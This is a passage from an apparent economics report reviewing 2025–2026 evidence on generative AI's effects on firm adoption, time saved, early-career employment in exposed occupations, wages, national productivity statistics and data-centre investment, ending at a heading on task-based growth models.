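*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four surveys and a university ran the Australian one. In the American and British surveys, staff recruited executives by telephone and verified their identities, which avoids the impostors common in paid online surveys of managers. The American results are the Atlanta Fed figures in the table above.

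On average, 69 percent of the firms used some form of AI. The most common use was generating text with language models, at 41 percent. The average gives more weight to large employers everywhere except Australia, so it is closer to the share of workers whose firms use AI than to the share of firms that use it.

| | United States | Britain | Germany | Australia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
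| Executives' own use, hours a week | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No effect on employment, past three years | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | Over 90% |
| No effect on productivity, past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Expected effect on productivity, next three years | +2.3% | +1.9% | +0.9% | +0.9% | +1.4% |

The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About 28 percent didn't use it at all, and 7 percent used it for more than five hours. In Britain, the only country with an earlier survey, average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year.

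About nine in ten respondents reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The average reported gain in productivity across all firms was 0.29 percent, and the average effect on employment was close to zero.

The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4 percent, output rising by 0.8 percent and employment falling by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. The expected job losses were largest in Britain (1.4 percent) and the United States (1.2 percent). British executives who expected cuts thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more departures. Still, 60 percent of executives expected no effect on productivity, and 63 percent expected none on employment.

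Yotzov and colleagues also asked about 3,000 American employees the same questions. The employees expected AI to *raise* employment at their firms by 0.5 percent and productivity by 0.9 percent. Executives know more about hiring plans, which is a reason to give their answers more weight. But both groups were forecasting only for their own firms, so their answers leave out firms that don't exist yet and jobs that appear elsewhere when customers spend the money they save.

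The averages are also less precise than they look, because executives chose among five answers and Yotzov and colleagues counted a "small" effect as 2.5 percent and a "large" one as 7.5 percent. The 12 percent who expected a large gain therefore account for more than half of the predicted rise in productivity (0.12 × 7.5 = 0.9 points). An executive who thought AI had raised productivity by half a percent had no answer that fit and may well have chosen "no impact".

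Executives in these panels have made useful forecasts about their own firms, but only for sales and employment one year ahead. A three-year forecast about a fast-changing technology is much harder. British executives raised their forecast of the productivity gain from 1.5 to 1.9 percent in less than a year.

### From hours of use to hours saved

Survey figures on use can be combined into an estimate for the whole economy:

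share of hours saved = share of workers using AI × share of their hours that AI assists × time saved per assisted hour.

In spring 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job in the past week. AI assisted 6.3 percent of all hours, which is about 16 percent of the users' own hours if they work as long as everyone else (6.3 ÷ 39.2). The time saved comes from a separate question, in which users estimate how many more hours they would have needed last week to do the same work without AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, put the total at 2.2 percent of all work hours, up from 1.4 percent in late 2024. That is about 34 minutes saved for every 100 minutes of use (2.17 ÷ 6.3), so

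0.392 × 0.161 × 0.344 = 0.022, or 2.2 percent.

The result has to match the survey's total, because the last input is that total divided by hours of use. Changing the inputs one at a time shows how much each affects the result. The table below replaces the number of users with Gallup's count, varies hours between the lowest and highest values consistent with the November 2024 answers, and varies time saved across the 15 to 50 percent gain found in most trials.

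| Input changed | Usual value | Alternative | Share of all hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.2% |
| Workers using AI | 39% | 50% | 2.8% |
| Users' hours assisted by AI | 16% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Users' hours assisted by AI | 16% | 25% | 3.4% |
| Time saved per assisted hour | 34% | 15% | 0.9% |
| Time saved per assisted hour | 34% | 50% | 3.2% |

The share of users' hours that involve AI matters most. Its plausible range changes the answer about fourfold, and it has room to grow, since five-sixths of users' hours involve no AI. The time saved per hour matters nearly as much, and the number of users, which gets most of the attention, matters least.

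A saving of 2.2 percent of hours implies a smaller percentage gain in output. For late 2024, Bick and colleagues first weighted the hours by wages, because AI users earn more than average, which raised the saving from 1.4 to 1.9 percent. They then multiplied by labour's share of production costs, 0.57, because the amount of capital stays the same when people work faster. That gave a potential one-off gain in productivity of 1.1 percent.

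They were reassured that their figures implied a gain of 33 percent per hour of use, close to the 27 percent average in several trials. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on using the midpoint of a very wide range for hours. Without the wage weights, the lowest estimate of hours would imply a gain of about 108 percent per hour and the highest about 26 percent.

### How far to trust what people report

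People can probably remember whether they used AI last week, but estimating how long the same work would have taken without it is much harder. In METR's trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 31 percent of recent users said AI had saved them one to two hours. Answers in the Real-Time Population Survey were similar, but respondents to both surveys could be misjudging the time saved in the same way.

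A survey's answer options can also hide large gains. The highest option in the Real-Time Population Survey is "more than 4 additional hours", so someone whose agent saves 20 hours a week gives the same answer as someone who saves five. A third of daily users already chose that option in late 2024. This cap may be one reason reported savings per hour of use haven't risen since then, even though the models have improved greatly.

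Even an accurately reported time saving may not benefit the employer. A worker who finishes a report an hour early can start another task or take a longer lunch, and Bick and colleagues warn that the longer lunch raises welfare but leaves productivity unchanged. That could help explain why workers report saving time while nine in ten executives see no effect. Executives would also find it very hard to notice a 2 percent gain spread over three years, when so much else affects sales.

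## Employment and pay in occupations exposed to AI

In a large sample of US payroll records, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. It grew by about 10 percent among people of the same age in other occupations. Since 2022, however, unemployment has risen no faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Nine in ten executives surveyed said AI hadn't affected employment at their firms. Payroll records provide a check on such answers, but they don't show why a job disappeared, and economists disagree about how much of the change AI caused.

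### Comparing occupations by exposure

Most studies rank occupations by exposure, divide them into five groups and compare how employment in each group changed after ChatGPT's release. Many also compare young workers with older ones. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, calculate

(young, exposed − young, other) − (older, exposed − older, other),

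where each term is roughly a percentage change in employment. Subtracting the second bracket removes anything that affected all ages in the exposed occupations equally, such as weak demand for software. It can't remove something that hurt only the young people in them.

The result also depends on the measure of exposure. The most widely used measure, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, gives a task full weight if GPT-4 could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if that would require additional software. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report from Anthropic, combines what models could do with what people use them for. The two measures can give different results, as they do for medical secretaries, who use AI far less than their potential exposure suggests.

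Several other changes around the time ChatGPT appeared could be mistaken for effects of AI if they hit exposed occupations harder. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Many firms had overhired after the pandemic and were cutting back. Remote work had made it harder to train beginners, and a 2022 tax change stopped firms from deducting the full cost of software development immediately. A review from Brookings, a think tank, also lists tariffs and immigration, since some occupations rely on immigrant workers much more than others.

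### When cheaper work means more jobs

Economists couldn't predict from exposure alone whether employment will rise or fall, even if they measured exposure perfectly. If AI reduces the labour needed for a product, the price may fall and customers may buy more. Employment then depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in purchases for each 1 percent cut in price.

Suppose 100 people produce 100 units of something, and AI cuts the labour per unit by 20 percent. If wages are the only cost and firms pass on the whole saving, the price also falls by 20 percent. The product could be custom software, which many small businesses would buy if it were cheaper, or payroll processing, which a firm will buy once a month at almost any price.

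| | Elasticity | Units sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | | 100 | 100 |
| Custom software | 2 | 156 | 125 |
| Payroll processing | 0.2 | 105 | 84 |

The same technology creates 25 jobs in one business and removes 16 in the other. In this simple case, employment rises whenever the elasticity is above 1, but real cases are less favourable to workers. If wages were only half of the cost, the price would fall by 10 percent, and even the software business would need 99 people instead of 100. If firms kept the whole saving as profit, both businesses would need only 80 each.

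### Young workers in the payroll data

The most influential study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

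| Group | Change in employment, November 2022–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | About +10% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

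By this measure the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months. The first version of the paper reported 13 percent, using a statistical model that allowed for shocks to individual firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasise the simpler comparison, partly because it requires no modelling choices. The firm-adjusted estimates still indicate a decline, but they changed more than the simple comparison did when the team improved its matching of job titles to occupations.

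Firms hired fewer young people, which is much less visible than a round of layoffs. The rate at which young people left their employers fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

The decline was also steepest in occupations where people use AI to replace work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which users mostly hand over whole tasks from those in which they mostly work with the model. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing over whole tasks was associated with about 10 percent lower employment growth for workers aged 22–25 and almost no difference for those over 50. Working with the model was associated with flat or rising employment. Younger workers may be more affected because AI can reproduce beginners' textbook knowledge more easily than experienced workers' practical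 judgement.

### Other explanations for the gap

Two studies from January 2026, one by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet and the other by Morgan Frank and colleagues, found that hiring in exposed occupations began to weaken after interest rates rose but before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate. That test is fairly weak because the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening for years after rates peaked.

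The timing of the decline is also a problem for the AI explanation. Models could do little of a junior employee's work in late 2022. In a February 2026 update with the broadest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which tracks the same data monthly, attributes the decline before then mostly to factors other than AI. The 19 percent figure includes the whole decline since November 2022, so it probably overstates AI's effect.

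Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. A return to the pre-pandemic level could explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17.

Adjusting for education weakens the result most. Young workers' employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the gap fell to 9 points after an adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation. In a second sample of firms, the adjustment reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, too small to distinguish from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as lost learning during the pandemic. Or AI may substitute directly for what graduates learn, in which case the adjustment removes part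 of AI's effect. Education can't explain the whole gap, though, because it also appears among occupations in which under 30 percent of workers have degrees.

Researchers still disagree about whether remote work explains much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link weakened greatly when they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll records, and the link remained. The results may differ because the data do.

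The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs, and it leaves out firms founded after the sample begins. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 2 points in 2022–24, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The gaps are close in professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points). They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing *faster*. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains part of that.

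Meng and Chen checked the pattern in two other public sources. In employers' records to the end of 2025, employment of workers aged 22–24 in exposed industries fell by 16 percent relative to the other groups in their formula. In the government's monthly household survey, the relative decline for ages 22–25 was 12 percent by July 2025–September 2026. But the number of young people in exposed occupations had hardly changed in the survey, and the relative decline came from employment growth elsewhere. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight, the decline shrank to 2 percent, which could be due to chance.

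They also found that a similar gap, of 15 to 18 percent, had opened in the same industries after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Young people seeking a first job suffer most whenever firms stop hiring, so the gap alone is not good evidence of an effect from AI. However, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those downturns, and this time they didn't. The recent gap was also well outside the usual range for periods without a recession.

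### Denmark: the decline doesn't follow adoption

If AI caused the decline, it should show up mainly at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark, where take-up of AI is similar to America's and firms can hire and fire about as easily. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations such as software development, customer support and accounting. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours.

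Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 percent more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. Their earnings and hours didn't change relative to non-users' afterwards, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily or said they saved over an hour a day.

Denmark had a decline in early-career jobs similar to the American one. Early-career workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points from roughly 8 percent, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The estimates rule out an effect of more than about a third of a point at those workplaces. Since they were 43 percent of the total, adoption could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), or less than a quarter of the decline.

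Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that comparing adopters with other firms also has weaknesses. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and researchers measure adoption poorly. A firm may also stop hiring juniors before it adopts AI because it expects AI to do their work. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that AI could contribute to the decline in this way without any link to its use. Jobs may also disappear at firms without AI if adopters take their customers. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such spillovers and found little sign of them, as the 11 occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings held steady at 20 percent.

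The study has two other limitations. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots for work even where their employer did nothing to support it, so the study compares more AI use with less, rather than with none. The records also end in December 2024, before agents that could carry out long tasks were widely used. The Danish results are strong evidence that early chatbots didn't change pay or hours much, but much weaker evidence about the effects of AI in 2026.

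### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer people?

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, summarises several other studies of firms that adopted AI, with mixed results. Economists at Ramp, which manages company expenses, found that employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms began paying for AI, and that the growth came from the firms that spent most per employee. Federal Reserve economists found no evidence that adoption reduced job postings. In the Census Bureau's business survey, only 5 percent of firms reported any effect on their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

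The mix of hires may change even when the total doesn't. Meng and Chen cite a study by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger that linked AI adoption to slower hiring of junior staff in the United States, and another that linked GitHub Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Cheaper coding could have either effect, depending on how much more software customers want.

The Ramp result does not establish that adopting AI creates jobs. Growing firms have more money to spend on new tools, and Ramp's customers include an unusually large number of technology companies. An adopter may also grow by taking business from a competitor, which adds no jobs to the economy.

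Texas data suggest that firms more exposed to AI have cut their job postings. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article, Dodini and Smith followed firms that advertised jobs both before and after ChatGPT's release. Firms whose earlier advertisements had a share of automatable tasks 10 percentage points higher than other firms' had reduced their postings by 5 to 6 percent relative to those firms by mid-2024, and by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026. They estimate that AI reduced total online job postings in Texas by 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025.

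They compared occupations within the same industry, so a general slump in technology hiring can't explain their result for occupations. But they measured exposure to AI, not whether employers had adopted it, and a job posting doesn't always lead to a hire. Nationally, postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to July 2026, according to SIEPR, even though developers are among the most exposed workers.

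Companies' own explanations for layoffs are weaker evidence than any of these studies. Brookings notes that crediting AI for job cuts looks better for an executive than admitting to having hired too many people. Some firms are also cutting staff to pay for their AI investments, so people lose their jobs even though AI isn't doing any of their work.

### Why the national figures barely move

The Budget Lab at Yale, working with Brookings, measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole labour market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and compared this with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the mix changed only slightly faster this time, and that the faster change began before ChatGPT. The share of workers in highly exposed jobs stayed steady. Yale's tracker still showed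 no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment in 2026, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

SIEPR calculates that between 2022 and 2026 the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. But these statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never worked aren't counted in any of these groups. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier.

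These findings are compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22–25 held about 7 percent of the jobs in the payroll sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A shortfall of about a fifth among these workers is less than 1 percent of all employment (0.07 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.008). The mix of occupations also wouldn't change if a firm replaced a junior programmer with a senior one. The Yale and Brookings researchers say their method could miss a small disruption, but not a large one.

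Computers and the internet also changed the mix of occupations slowly at first, so the comparison is reassuring about the pace so far but is little help in predicting later years.

### Pay has changed less than hiring

So far, pay in exposed occupations has not fallen along with employment, as we would expect it to if AI were simply replacing workers. In another Dallas Fed article, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis found that employment in the most exposed tenth of industries fell by 1 percent after late 2022, while total US employment grew by about 2.5 percent. Average weekly wages in those industries rose by 8.5 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5 percent and wages rose by 16.7 percent.

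Average pay may be misleading here, because when a firm stops hiring beginners, its average wage rises even if nobody gets a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at the pay of people who stayed with the same employer and of new hires. Among those who stayed, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young hires had no clear relationship with exposure. Both differences were small compared with the change in employment, but the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

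Davis also asked whether the effect depends on how much more an occupation pays experienced workers than beginners. Across 205 occupations, this premium was typically 40 percent, and at that level AI exposure had no clear relationship with wage growth. In occupations with no premium, wage growth was 0.28 percentage points a year lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. In occupations with the largest premiums, it was about 0.2 points a year higher. This is consistent with the idea that AI replaces what beginners know and helps people who know more, although occupations with large premiums also differ from others in many other ways.

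Employers may also be slow to change wages, so pay may respond later than hiring. One way it might respond is through workers changing occupation. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, and the earnings of the users who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. There were too few of them to affect the average, and chatbots may not explain the faster growth, because people often change occupation for better pay anyway.

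## Productivity in the national statistics

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That matches its average rate since 1947. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, because output grew 3.7 percent and hours worked grew 0.1 percent, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

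The table compares these figures with earlier periods. Most of the averages come from the November release and the August one, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The internet-boom figure is Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's estimate, and the 2023–25 figure comes from Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year |
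|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| Start of 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but no faster than its long-run average and much more slowly than during the internet boom.

### Why one quarter says little

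Quarterly productivity growth is usually converted to an annual rate, which shows how much productivity would rise if it kept growing at that pace for a year. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by about 0.9 percent before this conversion. Because the headline figure is annualized, an error of a quarter of a percent in measured output would move it by a full percentage point.

Quarterly productivity growth swings widely even when little has changed. It was −0.9 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 5.2 percent in the third. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the first estimate for the third quarter, 4.9 percent, to heavy business investment in AI. Growth then slowed to 1.6 percent and 0.8 percent in the next two quarters.

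Revisions add to the uncertainty. The table shows how the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for five recent quarters changed between an earlier release and a later one.

| Quarter | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

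The average revision, up or down, was 0.7 points. Estimates of growth over a full year are steadier, but they are also revised. In January the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported growth of 1.9 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2025, and by August it had raised the figure to 2.5 percent. That 0.6-point revision is larger than many forecasts of AI's yearly effect.

### The pickup began before AI spread

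A staff paper by Carollo and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve published on 12 November 2026, finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that came before generative AI spread. The views are the authors' own, not the Fed's, and they finished most of the analysis in June.

Their main argument is about timing, since Batten dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for a month and few firms could have built it into their work. According to a summary by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), Carollo and colleagues also find that firms tend to use AI in only a few functions, such as IT, marketing and finance. Its use in research and development, where it might do most for long-run growth, is still fairly low. They expect broad gains only once firms use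 AI in their core production, automate more tasks and pay for training and reorganisation.

The timing shows that something other than AI started the pickup, though AI could have taken over as the original causes faded. But if AI's contribution had been growing quickly, and nothing else had changed, productivity growth should have risen. Instead it slowed, from 2.9 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2024 to 2.5 percent a year later and 2.1 percent in the latest figures. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from a third to 45 percent. The slowdown is small enough to be noise, but it isn't evidence of a growing AI boom.

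The strong figures have several other explanations. Economists interviewed in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) note that output has grown quickly while the labour force has grown slowly. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (February 2026) adds that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from less productive industries such as construction, and that temporary employment has fallen sharply. Both changes raise average productivity without making anyone more productive. If 1 percent of workers leave, and they produced half as much per hour as the average worker, measured productivity rises by about 0.5 percent. A gap of this size between output and employment growth is also not unusual. It has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since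 1950.

The Economist also made a rough estimate of AI's contribution. The share of work hours involving generative AI rose 1.6 points, from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. If AI makes people 15 to 30 percent more productive in those hours, the increase in use would raise overall productivity by about 0.25 to 0.5 percent over the year. The Economist considers this almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively. Even the upper figure is less than a quarter of current productivity growth.

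### The case that AI is already contributing

Some economists read the pickup differently. In *Remarks at the Hoover Institution Monetary Policy Conference 2026* (Goolsbee, 2026), Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee recalled arguing in an earlier talk that the increase looked related to technology and AI rather than to one-off changes from the pandemic or remote work, though he acknowledged that the data are noisy. "Technology and AI" is broader than generative AI, so an acceleration that began in 2023 is less of a problem for his view.

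Companies also increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity with investors, as the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes, though they have an interest in sounding up to date. US executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI had raised productivity, but measured gains lagged behind perceived ones. The reported gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than cost cutting.

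The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the sector rose by 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data processing. Its output per worker usually grows quickly, but the average since 2010 was only 7.7 percent a year.

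The sector employs 1.8 percent of workers, but the same data imply that each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector accounts for roughly 7 percent of output. Its growth was 6 percentage points faster than usual, which would add about 0.4 points to productivity growth in the whole economy (0.07 × 6.0). The effect would be slightly smaller if calculated at current prices, because the sector's prices have risen more slowly than others. It would still be large enough to matter, and 0.4 points is close to the top of The Economist's range.

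It isn't clear, however, that the extra growth comes from using AI. The information sector includes data centres, which need a lot of equipment and few staff, so opening more of them raises output per worker even if nobody in the sector works differently. It also includes firms that sell AI. Carollo and colleagues find that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Rapid growth in making a technology can come well before gains from using it. Similarly, computer manufacturers supplied a large part of the productivity boom of the late 1990s. The figure also covers only one year, and the sector's growth varies a lot from year to year.

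A better test is whether productivity has accelerated most in the industries that use AI most. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed study by Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), found that productivity grew faster in industries with higher AI adoption. But a small set of industries accounted for most of the gains since late 2022, and adoption explained little of the change in each industry's contribution to overall productivity growth.

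Syverson (2026) made a similar comparison using the change in each sector's contribution to national productivity growth. Looking at the change is useful because sectors such as information were growing quickly long before they adopted generative AI. He measured adoption by the share of firms using AI in 2025, giving larger employers more weight. Sectors that had adopted more AI saw larger increases in their contributions, but the relationship may be due to chance. There are few broad sectors to compare, so even a real effect could easily be indistinguishable from chance.

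Manufacturing's slow productivity growth is poor evidence that AI explains the faster growth elsewhere. Manufacturers report less AI use than most office industries, and their productivity rose by only 0.9 percent over the year to mid-2026, but it had also barely grown between 2007 and 2019.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP long before it makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as output immediately. Developers planned more than $1 trillion of new US data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. Carollo and colleagues' middle scenario, based on projects announced by May 2026, has related investment reaching an annual rate of more than $880 billion, or over 2 percent of GDP, by the end of 2027, according to 金融界.

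Much of this spending doesn't add to American output. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up all spending and then subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $50 million on imported chips and servers, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $50 million and GDP rises by $50 million. Carollo and colleagues estimate that imports make up about half of data-centre spending.

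Spending must also keep rising to add to growth. Suppose data-centre investment is $200 billion higher this year than last, and half of the increase goes on imports. The increase then adds $100 billion to GDP, or about 0.3 percent of a $31 trillion economy. If investment stays at the new level next year, it adds nothing to that year's growth.

In a widely quoted estimate, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Economist. If that figure counts imported equipment in full, the domestic contribution would be nearer 45 percent. Growth was also weak in that period, which makes any one component's share look large. Without the investment boom, GDP wouldn't necessarily have been lower by the full amount, because some of the builders, electricity and money would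 have gone to other projects. The boom has also pushed up the prices of memory chips and other equipment, which can squeeze other firms' investment budgets.

The effect on productivity is smaller still. Building data centres adds hours worked as well as output, so it raises output per hour only if its workers produce more per hour than the average worker. Once a data centre opens, it raises labour productivity through capital deepening, whereas time saved by using AI can also raise total factor productivity (TFP).

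Estimates differ on total factor productivity (TFP) growth, the gains that don't come from investment. The Economist cites San Francisco Fed research that finds these gains close to zero, while later figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics attribute 0.8 percentage points of 2025's labour productivity growth to TFP. Neither estimate isolates AI's contribution. *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (Axios, 2026) reports that some Fed officials saw clearer signs of AI investment raising demand than of widespread productivity gains.

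### How large an effect would stand out

The size of normal swings gives a rough idea of how long an AI effect would take to become visible. Across the eleven quarters from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026, quarterly growth rates had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If the swings are independent, the average over *n* quarters has a standard error of 1.9/√*n*. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise at the usual 5 percent significance level, the rise has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The number of quarters needed is then

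*n* = (2.8 × 1.9 ÷ effect)².

An effect of one percentage point a year would take 28 quarters, or seven years, to detect, and an effect half that size would take four times as long.

| AI's effect on annual growth, points | Comparable estimate | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Congressional Budget Office's allowance for AI | About 700 |
| 0.25 | The Economist, lower figure | About 110 |
| 0.5 | The Economist, upper figure | 28 |
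| 0.8 | Aghion and Bunel, if AI matches computers | 11 |
| 1.3 | Aghion and Bunel, if AI matches electricity | 4 |
| 8 | GDP growth of about 10 percent, with little growth in hours | Under 1 |

The formula could overstate these waits, because strong quarters often follow weak ones and the swings partly cancel out. As a result, growth measured over a full year has stayed between 1.9 and 3.3 percent since the start of 2024. If the noise in longer averages is half what the formula implies, each wait falls by three-quarters, to seven years for a half-point effect and a little under two years for a one-point effect.

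But using the formula also requires knowing how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which economists don't know. Productivity growth since the end of 2019 is 0.7 percentage points above the rate of the previous business cycle, but only 0.1 points above the average since 1947. More data on current growth can't settle which of these is the right baseline. Productivity growth has also sped up or slowed down for a decade at a time in the past, so even a clear rise could have a cause other than AI.

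Productivity growth averaged about 2.3 percent a year over the eight quarters to the third quarter of 2026, with a margin of error of 1.3 points either way. Compared with the 1.5 percent of 2007–19, that is consistent with anything from a loss of half a point a year to a gain of two points. The national figures are therefore good evidence against AI already adding several points a year, but almost no evidence against a gain of half a point.

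### Could unmeasured investment be hiding a gain?

Under the productivity J-curve, uncounted work on reorganisation could be hiding a real gain, but firms would have to be doing a lot of it. Early in the curve, the statistics understate productivity growth by roughly the yearly *increase* in hidden investment, measured as a share of output. Hiding half a percentage point of growth in a $31 trillion economy takes an increase of about $155 billion a year. At $150,000 per full-time employee, firms would need roughly a million more people redesigning work or training colleagues instead of producing anything the statistics count, and another million on top of that the next year.

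That is possible for a year or two. It would involve well under 1 percent of the workforce each year, spread over many firms, so few surveys would detect it. Companies do report some activity of this kind. In a New York Fed survey that Carollo and colleagues cite, firms whose jobs AI might affect were more likely to report retraining staff than laying them off. But executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week probably aren't overseeing a reorganisation on this scale, and The Economist judges that it has barely begun.

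Unmeasured work would have to increase by $620 billion every year to hide a two-point gain. After two years, the total increase would exceed the annual rate of data-centre investment projected for the end of 2027, and it would be hard to miss in firms' payrolls and consultancy bills. Unmeasured investment could plausibly be hiding a few tenths of a point of growth now, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

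## Economic models that turn time saved on tasks into growth

Economists can't yet tell from national statistics how much AI adds to productivity, so most long-range forecasts come from task-based models. These models treat production as a large number of tasks that people or machines perform. Economists take AI's saving on a single task, usually measured in an experiment, and calculate what it would add to the whole economy.

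### Hulten's theorem

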